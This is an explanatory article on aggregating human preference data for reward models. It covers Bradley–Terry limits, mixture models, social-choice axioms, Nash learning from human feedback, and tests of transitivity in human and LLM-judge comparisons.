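| Everyone switches at random between A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A | 50%, 0%, 50% | half the time | never |
| Everyone is indifferent and flips a coin | 33% each | half the time | always |

The Bradley–Terry model fits all four populations perfectly by giving the answers equal scores. But the developer should treat the populations differently. In the first, a personalised chatbot could give everyone their favourite answer, while in the last, nobody would care which answer they got.

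Different mixes of rankings can produce the same percentages even when the splits are uneven. Three answers form three pairs, so the data contain three percentages, but describing how common each of the six possible rankings is takes five. The sixth follows because they add up to 100%. With ten answers, there are 45 pairs and more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

Asking for the best of three distinguishes the first population from the second but not the second from the fourth. Complete rankings wouldn't distinguish those two either, because indifferent people who must rank three answers will produce all six rankings equally often. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask people twice or let them declare a tie.

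*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. It describes the responses to each pair with three quantities: which answer people favour on average, how much of their disagreement is persistent, and how often they would rather not choose. Single forced choices from anonymous people determine only the first. Persistent disagreement equals twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person contradicts herself. For the first population in the table it is 2 × (50% − 0%), or 1, the maximum. For the last two it is 0, and the only questions about pairs that can distinguish them are those that offer a tie option.

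The formula assumes that a person's two replies are independent once we know her type. If she remembers her first reply and repeats it, her preferences will look more settled than they are. The third quantity also combines ties, refusals and incomparability, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity of a "tie" discussed in the section on completeness.

Each pair would need a lot of data. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single choices per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 replies on a form that allowed ties. Their rule for choosing whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the model, or ask people for more information worked reliably only with all three kinds of data. Their formal guarantee requires far more data. With the thresholds from the simulation, 95% confidence about a single pair takes roughly 9,000 repeated judgements and 36,000 single choices.

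### What a third option adds

Raheja and Pochhi state in their survey that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences when annotators differ, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), and its claim is narrower.

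Chidambaram and colleagues assume that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between people. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set. Every pair of answers then splits the population evenly, whatever the weights are, so they can't be recovered from one pairwise choice per person, even with infinitely many people. If each person instead picks the best of three answers, the choices identify the distribution of weights, as the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in a 2012 paper. Their theorem requires that the answers' features vary enough, that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails, and that people's weights be unrelated to the answers they see.

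A third option isn't strictly necessary, because many varied pairwise choices from the same person also identify her weights, an exception the survey omits. But the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, which makes this approach impractical for a large reward model.

Chidambaram and colleagues compared training on pairs with training on choices from three options, using simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best-matching models predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly after training on pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on choices from three options. Models trained on much more data, with the true types known, reached 76.0% and 77.3%. The third option helped, but the models still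 did not learn most of the difference between the personalities. Some of the gain may arise simply because a choice from three options conveys more information than a choice from two.

Other results concern populations made up of a few groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that with two groups and at least five answers, pairwise data determine the scores and group sizes except in a vanishingly small set of cases, such as two groups of equal size with opposite scores. Four answers are too few because the data contain only six percentages and there are seven unknowns.

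*MoPLEx* (2026) uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, and notes that rankings of m answers can't always identify k groups if m is at most 2k − 1. By that condition, identifying two groups in every case requires rankings of at least four answers. This is compatible with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who show that indistinguishable sets of two groups exist but are rare. With finite data, however, groups that are close to one of these exceptions are also hard to separate. In a simulation in *MoPLEx* with three or four groups, learning from pairs did no better than random guessing. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns researchers to be very careful when interpreting the groups such a model finds.

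### A mixture model, step by step

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fit several orders to pairwise choices. They mostly study choices made by language models, but the method also applies to people's choices. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model in three steps.

1. Noise. With probability α the chooser flips a coin, and otherwise she follows the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of picking x over y becomes α/2 + (1 − α)P(x over y). If α is 0.2, a 95% chance under Bradley–Terry falls to 86%, and no item can win more than 90% of the time.
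2. Components. The model has several sets of scores, called components, each with its own α. For every choice it draws component k with probability πₖ and then applies the first step to that component's scores. Three equally likely components with widely spaced scores can reproduce the two-thirds cycle.
3. Number of components. The model shares out the total probability as if breaking a stick. The first component gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on, up to five components. This setup, a truncated Dirichlet process prior, favours solutions in which a few components have most of the weight.

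Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This number is 3 when three components are equally likely and lower when one of them dominates. On synthetic data generated by the model, the fitting procedure recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. This is a favourable test, since real choices may not follow the model.

### Evidence for more than one order

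The researchers had seven language models compare every possible pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two were about which joke is funnier and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had already collected many people's choices.

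Before fitting the mixture, Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single order with independent noise could explain the choices. Under that assumption, if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. They measured how far the choices fell short of this, then simulated 1,000 datasets from a single order to see how large a shortfall chance would produce. The observed shortfall was significantly larger for every language model and task in their table of controlled tests, which fixed the prompt wording and the order of presentation. The table lists only language models, so it doesn't show that people's choices fail the test.

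The test rules out less than the paper claims. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but they also acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several orders. One order can produce such a shortfall if two versions of the same answer are easier to compare than two different answers, as in the earlier example of the improved answer C⁺. A cycle is stronger evidence of several orders. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Apart from chance, noise around one order can produce that pattern only if it systematically favours one side of a comparison.

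The mixture model gave these effective numbers of components:

| Chooser | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 (unreliable fit) | 2.99 |

In the human data, the largest component had 59% of the weight and favored sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favored sparing doctors, executives and other high-status people who were obeying the law. The third had 15%. The components could reflect three groups of people, or the same people applying different considerations on different occasions, and we can't tell which from pooled choices. Chawla and colleagues found that the mixture usually predicted language models' choices on held-out pairs at least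 as well as a single order did, but they don't report this check for the human data.

Finding several components also doesn't mean that a model has several values. City populations have only one correct order, yet OLMo 3 7B had an effective 4.86 components on that task. Counts this close to five are doubtful, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five components less well than smaller numbers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two of its components and 41st in its main one, which suggests confusion about Denver.

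The mixture model also doesn't explain all the violations the test found. Gemma 4 31B failed the single-order test on the Moral Machine, but the mixture model fitted only one component to its choices. A single component always satisfies the condition that Gemma's choices violated, so something other than a mixture must explain the violations. The same is true of OLMo on half-lives, where the violations were among the largest in the study.

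### What one score does to a divided population

Ranking answers by total wins, as Bradley–Terry does when the data cover all pairs equally, is a voting rule known as the Borda count. It doesn't always rank the majority's favourite first. In the earlier example where A won 6 of 10 comparisons with each of B and C but B had more wins overall, the choices could have come from six people who rank A ≻ B ≻ C and four who rank B ≻ C ≻ A. Bradley–Terry ranks B first, although A is the favourite of 60% of people. That isn't obviously a mistake, since B is everyone's first or second choice and A is last for four of the ten people.

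The fitted scores also don't measure average benefit. Suppose three-quarters of people score A above B by 1, and the rest score B above A by 5. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 55% of the time, so a single fit puts A ahead by 0.2, even though B is ahead by 0.5 on average. A population in which everyone puts A ahead by 0.2 would produce the same data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences can't identify the average reward in general, and that DPO also follows the Borda count.

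Xiao and colleagues prove that if each pair of answers has exactly one label, Bradley–Terry gives the top rank to any answer that wins all its comparisons. If the labels form a full ranking, Bradley–Terry reproduces it. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice. But a single label records one person's preference, which may differ from the majority's. If 60% of people prefer A to each of three other answers, and a different randomly chosen person judges each pair, A wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time.

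When each pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the model. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule). This rule puts A first in the example with ten people. It ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a unanimous one, and it still ties all three answers in the Condorcet cycle.

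Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, find a more basic failure when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. They consider two requirements from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, the result must rank x above y.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking that a weighted sum can produce, the result must be that ranking.

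They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both. Their proof starts from three answers, to which we can give concrete features. Suppose 60% of people like formality and 40% dislike it, but everyone values accuracy:

| Answer | Formality | Accuracy | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

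The 60% rank the answers A ≻ B ≻ C and the 40% rank them in reverse, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. A is one point more formal than B, so formality gets a weight of 0.27 per point. B is one point more formal than C and also one point more accurate, but the gap is still 0.27, so accuracy gets a weight of zero although everyone values it. If one new answer is 0.2 points more accurate and 0.1 points less formal than another, everyone prefers it, but the fitted weights rank it lower.

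Adding that comparison to the data would raise the weight on accuracy. But Ge and colleagues prove that in some datasets the other comparisons outweigh it, and the fitted ranking reverses a preference that everyone in the data shares. Bradley–Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when the ranking isn't restricted to a weighted sum and the numbers of comparisons are equal. Real reward models fall between these two cases, because their last step is usually a weighted sum but training can also change the features. The theorem gives no estimate of how often violations occur in practice.

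Ge and colleagues prove that any rule using only majority preferences violates Pareto optimality if its scores must be a weighted sum. Their own rule, "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality", restricts the Copeland approach to rankings that respect every unanimous preference. It also follows the majority ranking when that ranking is consistent, and puts an answer first if most people do. A winning answer still wins if someone moves it up their ranking. They state these guarantees for complete rankings from each person, which RLHF datasets rarely contain. None of the guarantees determines how to rank the answers in the Condorcet cycle, because it has no unanimous preference, majority favourite or consistent majority ranking.

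### Keeping the pairwise preferences

A developer can also drop the single score and work directly with the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the Nash equilibrium described earlier, a policy that no rival beats on average. When three answers form a cycle with equal majorities, this policy gives each one a third of the time.

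The mixture changes when the majorities differ in size. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 65%, the equilibrium gives A 33% of the time, B 50% and C 17%. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In the example with ten people, it therefore gives A every time, even to the four who like A least.

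Because Nash learning uses only pairwise probabilities, it can't distinguish populations that split evenly on every pair. For all four populations in the first table, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives B, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first population. The developer also loses the ability to score candidates one at a time. A model that takes two answers as input has to compare every pair, so ranking 50 candidates takes 1,225 comparisons.

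The model from Huang and colleagues described earlier largely avoids that drawback by giving each answer an ordinary reward and a vector that can represent cycles. They included the reward because a high enough one lets an answer beat everything in a cycle, which vectors alone can't always represent. If the vectors are points on a circle, for example, each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced answers then form a cycle, but any fourth point on the circle loses to at least one of them. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented together with an answer that beats all its members.

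When the model splits comparisons into a reward and a cyclic part, a nonzero cyclic part is not evidence that anyone's preferences, or even the majority's, form a cycle. In the theorem behind the model, an answer's reward is its average log-odds of winning against the whole set. Suppose the set contains three answers, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The majority ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, with no cycle. But the rewards are 0.27 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.87 for C, so B has the highest reward, and the decomposition needs a cyclic part of 0.73 to restore A's lead over B. The rewards also change if the developer adds or removes answers.

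Both approaches produce one policy for everyone. In the Condorcet cycle, a random answer gives each person their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite just as often, whereas a developer who knew the groups could always give people their favourite. Learning the groups requires richer data, such as many choices from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated this with polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using 32 questions per user. They trained a model for each inferred group, then combined the models into one policy designed to minimise the largest loss any group has relative to its own best model. The worst-off group's loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

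## Testing whether comparisons are consistent with weak orders

The estimation methods in the last two sections assume that people's choices reflect one or more orders. Whether the choices are consistent with any order is a separate question. The simplest test requires people to compare each pair only once, but it can't distinguish a cyclic preference from a mistake. The other tests require repeated choices, and they make different assumptions about why a person picks A one day and B the next.

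### Circular triads

Suppose a rater compares five answers, A to E, two at a time, and must pick one from each pair. The five answers form ten pairs and ten triads, or groups of three. A triad is circular if her choices within it form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Two of the eight possible sets of choices in a triad are circular, so a person who flips a coin every time produces 2.5 circular triads on average.

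The number of circular triads can be calculated from how many wins each answer has. In every triad that isn't circular, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with w wins therefore beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, and summing this over all answers gives the number of triads that aren't circular. Five answers form 10 triads. If the rater's choices follow a ranking, the answers have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 and no triads are circular. If every answer has two wins, the sum is 5 and the other 5 triads are circular, which is the maximum for five answers.

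In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith defined a "coefficient of consistence" as 1 minus the ratio of the number of circular triads to the maximum possible number. Choices that follow a ranking score 1, and the most circular set of choices scores 0. With five answers, choosing by coin flip scores 0.5 on average, but it scores a perfect 1 about 12% of the time, because 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of choices follow a ranking.

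The coefficient also depends heavily on which choice goes wrong. Suppose a rater's ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E and she makes a single slip:

| Her slip | Circular triads | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 0.8 |
| D over A | 2 | 0.6 |
| E over A | 3 | 0.4 |

In the last row, she is one choice away from a perfect ranking, yet she scores lower than someone choosing by coin flips would on average. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give a more extreme example. With 102 items, reversing one pair can create one cycle or 100, depending on the pair. They accept that a count of zero cycles indicates transitivity, but argue that any other count is a poor measure of how close people are to being transitive.

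Random mistakes alone will produce some circular triads. If a rater has a fixed ranking without ties and makes an independent mistake on each pair with probability e, a triad comes out circular with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% when e is 10%. So a researcher has to know the error rate to interpret the number of circular triads, and measuring it requires asking about the same pair more than once.

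*Extracting preference relations from data* points out that if a forced-choice form shows every pair once, the recorded relation is complete and has no ties by construction. Such a form therefore tests for linear orders rather than weak orders. A rater who is indifferent among three answers has a weak order, but if she picks at random, she will produce a circular triad a quarter of the time. If the form has a "tie" option, there are 27 ways to fill it in for three answers, and 13 of them are weak orders. The other 14 include Luce's pattern, in which A ties with B and B ties with C but C beats A.

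### Stochastic transitivity

When one person judges each pair many times, a researcher can work with P(x over y), the probability that she picks x over y. There are three common versions of transitivity for such probabilities. Each applies whenever P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 1/2:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(x over z) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(x over z) is at least the smaller of the other two.
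- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(x over z) is at least the larger of the other two.

Let x ≽ y mean that a person picks x over y at least half the time. With forced choices, this relation is always complete. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that it is also transitive, which makes it a weak order. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) state in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that the condition holds exactly when a utility function reproduces the relation.

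The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong version, because the score gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z. Chawla and colleagues' test of language models in the previous section checked this version. But comparisons based on a single order can violate it when the noise is correlated. In the earlier example with Thurstone's model, raters picked C⁺ over C 95% of the time and split evenly between C and B. Strong stochastic transitivity would require them to pick C⁺ over B at least 95% of the time, but they did so only 57% of the time.

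A person whose preferences are transitive at every moment can also fail the weak version, though that failure looks more serious. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, a student offers his adviser two meeting places at a time, and she always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her three rankings by distance form the Condorcet cycle from the previous section, with days in place of groups of people. Over many meetings, she therefore picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

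A mixture of linear orders puts a different limit on the probabilities. Suppose a person picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If each choice reflects some linear order, A is above B in all but 10% of the mixture, and B is above C in all but 10%. So both hold in at least 80% of it, and there A is also above C. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The triangle inequality requires that the probability of choosing A over C be no greater than the probability of choosing A over B plus the probability of choosing B over C. For forced choices among up to five outcomes, some mixture of linear orders fits the choice probabilities if and only if every triangle inequality holds. With six or more outcomes, further conditions apply.

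Neither test is a stricter form of the other:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of linear orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fits, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | holds | doesn't fit, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 |

(Moderate stochastic transitivity does guarantee the triangle inequality. If P(x over z) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, the left-hand side is at most the larger one, which can't exceed 1.)

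The weak version also works badly for people who are close to indifferent. It treats a probability of 0.500001 the same as certainty, so small chance variations in the data can decide the result. If someone chooses between every pair of five gambles by flipping a coin, 21 times per pair, there is an 88% chance that the majority choices contain a cycle, and more repetitions don't lower that chance. A proper statistical test has to allow for this, and Regenwetter and colleagues warn that with small samples such tests may still produce far too many false alarms.

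In a random utility model, a person draws a score for each outcome and picks the one that scores higher. Some authors use the name only for models with independent noise, but in general the scores may be correlated in any way. Each set of scores without ties puts the outcomes in a linear order, so the binary random utility model is the same as the mixture of linear orders. In *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, Doignon and Rexhep (2015) trace this result to Block and Marschak in 1960. Mixtures of weak orders also have a random utility form, with a modified rule for comparing scores. So passing the mixture test isn't evidence of several distinct orders, since Bradley–Terry choices pass it too.

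### Mixtures of weak orders

To test weak orders instead of linear ones, a researcher has to let people reply "no preference". P(x over y) and P(y over x) can then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a tie.

The basic condition comes from negative transitivity, which the first section used to define a weak order. If x ≻ z, then x ≻ y or y ≻ z, or both. So every order in the mixture that puts x above z also puts x above y or y above z, and therefore

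P(x over z) ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z).

With forced choices, this test is the triangle inequality rearranged, but with ties it is more demanding. Suppose a rater picks C over A 60% of the time, C over B 20% and B over A 20%, and otherwise reports no preference. Since 60% is more than 20% + 20%, no mixture of weak orders fits. These rates still satisfy the triangle inequality, and a mixture of semiorders fits them, because a person with a threshold can notice the large difference while missing both small ones. The test can therefore detect failures of transitive indifference, which can't be seen in forced choices.

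For three outcomes, these inequalities are the whole test, together with the requirements that probabilities aren't negative and that P(x over y) + P(y over x) is at most 1. For four outcomes they aren't enough. One of the extra conditions in the list that Escobedo and Yasmin (2020), in *Derivations of large classes of facet defining inequalities*, give for four outcomes amounts to this:

Suppose each comparison is made using a weak order drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and let P(A ~ B) be the probability that A and B are tied. Then any four outcomes A, B, C and D must satisfy P(A ~ B) + P(A ~ C) + P(A ~ D) ≤ 1 + P(B ~ C) + P(B ~ D) + P(C ~ D). This follows from the transitivity of ties, since any outcomes tied with A are also tied with each other. If the tie probabilities violate the inequality, no distribution over weak orders can produce them.

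Suppose a rater never ties B, C and D with each other but ties A with each of them half the time. A weak order in which B, C and D are not tied with each other can tie A with at most one of them, so the probabilities of the three ties can add up to at most 1, but hers add up to 1.5. If she otherwise splits her choices evenly, they satisfy every condition on three outcomes and violate only the condition on all four.

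We can describe all the conditions at once geometrically. Five outcomes give 20 ordered pairs, so we can write each weak order as a point with 20 coordinates, one for each pair. A coordinate is 1 if the first outcome in the pair is strictly better than the second, and 0 if not. A mixture is a weighted average of these points. All the possible averages form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the weak orders. To test the mixture, we check whether a person's choice probabilities lie inside the polytope. Each flat side, or facet, corresponds to one inequality.

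| Outcomes | Linear orders (corners) | Facets | Weak orders (corners) | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 75 | 106 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 541 | 75,834 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 | 4,683 | unknown |

Only 90 of the 75,834 inequalities for five outcomes involve just two or three outcomes. (Doignon and Rexhep print 75,843, probably by mistake, since Davis-Stober and colleagues and the count they cite both have 75,834.) A short list is unlikely for larger sets. Hudry showed that finding the weak order with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, and Doignon and Rexhep explain that this amounts to minimising a linear function over the weak order polytope. A list of inequalities that grew only polynomially would let the problem be solved in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP.

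Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the list by using an "extended formulation", a simpler polytope in more dimensions whose projection is the one we want. They build it from flows through a network. For weak orders, each node is the set of outcomes already placed, starting with the empty set and ending with all five. An arrow from one set to a larger one places the next outcome or group of tied outcomes. The order A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D ≻ E is then the path from the empty set to {A}, to {A, B, C}, to {A, B, C, D}, to the full set. Each path is a weak order, and a mixture of weak orders is one unit of flow divided among the paths in any proportions.

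P(x over y) is the total flow on the arrows that place x while y is still unplaced. A computer only has to look for a flow that reproduces the observed probabilities. For five outcomes the network has 211 arrows, so the test uses 211 inequalities, which keep the flow on each arrow from being negative, and a few dozen equations. For eight outcomes it has 6,305 arrows, which a computer can still handle easily, whereas Davis-Stober and colleagues know of no complete list of facets for more than five outcomes.

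### Experiments with gambles

Nearly all the human evidence comes from choices between gambles. The most influential experiment is in the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper "Intransitivity of Preferences". Eight students compared five gambles in which a better chance of winning went with a smaller prize. Each student judged all ten pairs 20 times and had to pick one gamble every time. Tversky put unrelated choices in between so that the students wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

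Tversky expected some participants to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. They would choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but when comparing the first and last, they would notice the difference in chances and choose the safer gamble. These choices form a cycle for the same reason as those of the annotators who put correctness first but couldn't detect small differences in it. Tversky found cycles in the majority choices and concluded that people can be systematically intransitive.

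Tversky's statistical analysis was flawed. When a hypothesis consists of inequalities, the best-fitting probabilities often lie on the boundary of the permitted region, and the usual chi-square distribution then gives the wrong significance levels. Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis correctly in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the correction. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again supported Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that the models it compared didn't include mixtures of orders.

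In their 2011 paper, Regenwetter and colleagues test mixtures of linear orders, using a corrected distribution whose shape depends on the polytope near the best-fitting point. They first reanalysed 107 data sets in which many people had made each choice. In 12 of them the choice proportions lay outside the polytope, and four of these violations were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. They give this result little emphasis because some of the studies let people revise their earlier choices, which makes the choices less independent.

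Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed Tversky's data and ran a new experiment, in which eighteen people judged every pair of five gambles 20 times. The gambles ranged from a 46% chance of $22.40 to a 29% chance of $28.00. They concluded that a mixture of linear orders could account for both sets of data. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* later applied the same test to people with a brain injury, using 15 choices per pair, and found that their preferences varied but were still transitive.

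All these tests used forced choices. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober ran the first test of the weak order mixture in 2012, and they let participants say they had no preference. They again used only five options, because nobody knew the polytope for six. They concluded that behaviour in Tversky's kind of task is consistent with weak orders that vary from one choice to the next.

### Birnbaum's objections

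The psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for intransitivity is weak but thinks this kind of test could easily miss it. His main example compares two people who each judge three gambles in 100 blocks of trials, with every pair appearing once in each block:

| Choices within a block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
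| A ≻ B ≻ C | 33 | 0 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 33 | 0 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| The reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| A over B, overall | 66% | 66% |
| B over C, overall | 67% | 66% |
| A over C, overall | 33% | 34% |

Person 1's choices are transitive in every block and person 2's in none, but their percentages are nearly the same and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. Birnbaum concludes that researchers should analyse whole patterns of choices instead of separate percentages.

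The mixture test could still be informative if every choice were an independent draw from the mixture, as Regenwetter and colleagues assume. A given cycle could then occur in at most 8/27 of the blocks, or about 30%, and person 2 would be far over that limit. But the published test used only the percentages, and Birnbaum presents evidence that the choices weren't independent. In the 2011 experiment, blocks close together in time were more alike than blocks far apart for 15 of the 18 participants, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. The participants' preferences apparently drifted, which could happen if people work out what they want while choosing.

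Birnbaum prefers a "true and error" model, in which a person has fixed preferences within a block and makes an independent mistake on each pair with probability e. If she sees the same pair twice in a block, she reverses her choice with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% reversal rate implies a 10% error rate. Researchers can use the error rates to estimate how often the underlying preferences are cyclic. In a study of 327 people who judged each pair of gambles twice, 78% made the same choice both times on one of the pairs, compared with the 55% expected if the two choices were independent. The true and error model fitted all ten pairs. Independence failed badly on every one, partly because different people had different preferences.

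Regenwetter and colleagues replied the same year that counting patterns has its own difficulties. The researcher must decide which choices belong to the same block and still treat the blocks as independent. It also takes far more data, since the ten pairwise choices among five gambles can form 1,024 patterns, and 20 blocks are too few to show how common each one is.

The two sides disagree more about method than about people. Birnbaum and a colleague had estimated that only about 1% of their participants were truly intransitive on a triad of gambles. Among the 183 most reliable participants, 77% had the same transitive order and another 9% had its exact reverse. One possible exception is a participant in the 2011 experiment who picked C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85% and E over D 90%, but E over B only 20%. If these choices came from a mixture of linear orders, the last figure would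 have to be at least 55%. Birnbaum says this may or may not be a real cycle, because it is the most striking of several groups of gambles one could have picked out. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's task in which many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. But as Jim's adviser shows, such violations alone don't rule out transitive preferences that change.

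These results are encouraging for AI feedback, but indirect. A gamble with one prize has two attributes, both numerical, whereas two chatbot answers can differ in honesty, tone, length and much else, which gives a rater more opportunity to change criteria from one pair to the next.

### Judgements of AI outputs

Most transitivity checks on AI outputs study AI judges, language models that developers use in place of human raters. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. They then asked three language models to compare answers and counted violations of transitivity:

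| Judge | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |

Despite the dataset's name, these rates describe only the AI judges. Jahan and colleagues report no such rate for people.

It isn't obvious what to compare the rates with. Jahan and colleagues call a triad "not testable" if one answer wins the first two comparisons, because the third can't complete a cycle. If they left such triads out of the total, a judge that chose at random would have a violation rate of 33% instead of 25%. If they counted every triad, a judge with one fixed ranking and a 5% error rate would have a violation rate of about 4.7%, the same as GPT-4o's. So a judge can have a rate of this size without having cyclic preferences.

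Other studies suggest that many cycles in AI judgements come from difficulty telling answers apart. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements generally became less transitive as the models it was comparing got closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo, and its rate of non-transitivity stayed high whichever models it compared. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't detect the differences in quality and relied on biases instead. Changing the instructions doesn't seem to help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

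A developer can eliminate cycles by having the judge score each answer separately and comparing the average scores, because numbers can't form a cycle. But transitivity and accuracy are different things. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), letting judges reason step by step before comparing two answers made them more accurate and also less transitive. In the other direction, a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly transitive and of little use. (The judges in all these studies are now old models, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.)

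Song and colleagues tested 20 language models on the gambles from Tversky's and similar experiments. Researchers can directly read the probability a model assigns to each possible reply, so these tests avoid the sampling error that complicates the human studies. Many of the models violated transitivity substantially and systematically. But the models were making their own choices between gambles, so the result is not evidence about how well they judge text, let alone about human raters.

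### What feedback datasets can't test

It would be natural to run the same tests on the human preferences that developers use for RLHF. Most datasets don't allow it:

| Test | What a rater has to provide | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triads | all three pairs among three answers to one prompt | most raters see one pair per prompt |
| Stochastic transitivity, or a mixture of linear orders | many choices on each of those pairs | each pair appears once |
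| Mixture of weak orders | the same, with a "no preference" option | repeated pairs, and often the option itself |
| True and error model | the complete triad, at least twice | repeated triads |

Some datasets contain complete triads that are transitive by construction. If a rater ranks four answers and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, the pairs can't form a cycle. The same goes for a procedure that fills in comparisons by transitivity, as Rodemann and colleagues recommend. SHP-2, the largest source in LFQA-HP-1M, takes its labels from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Since every label follows the scores, the labels for a question can't form a cycle even if the voters' preferences do.

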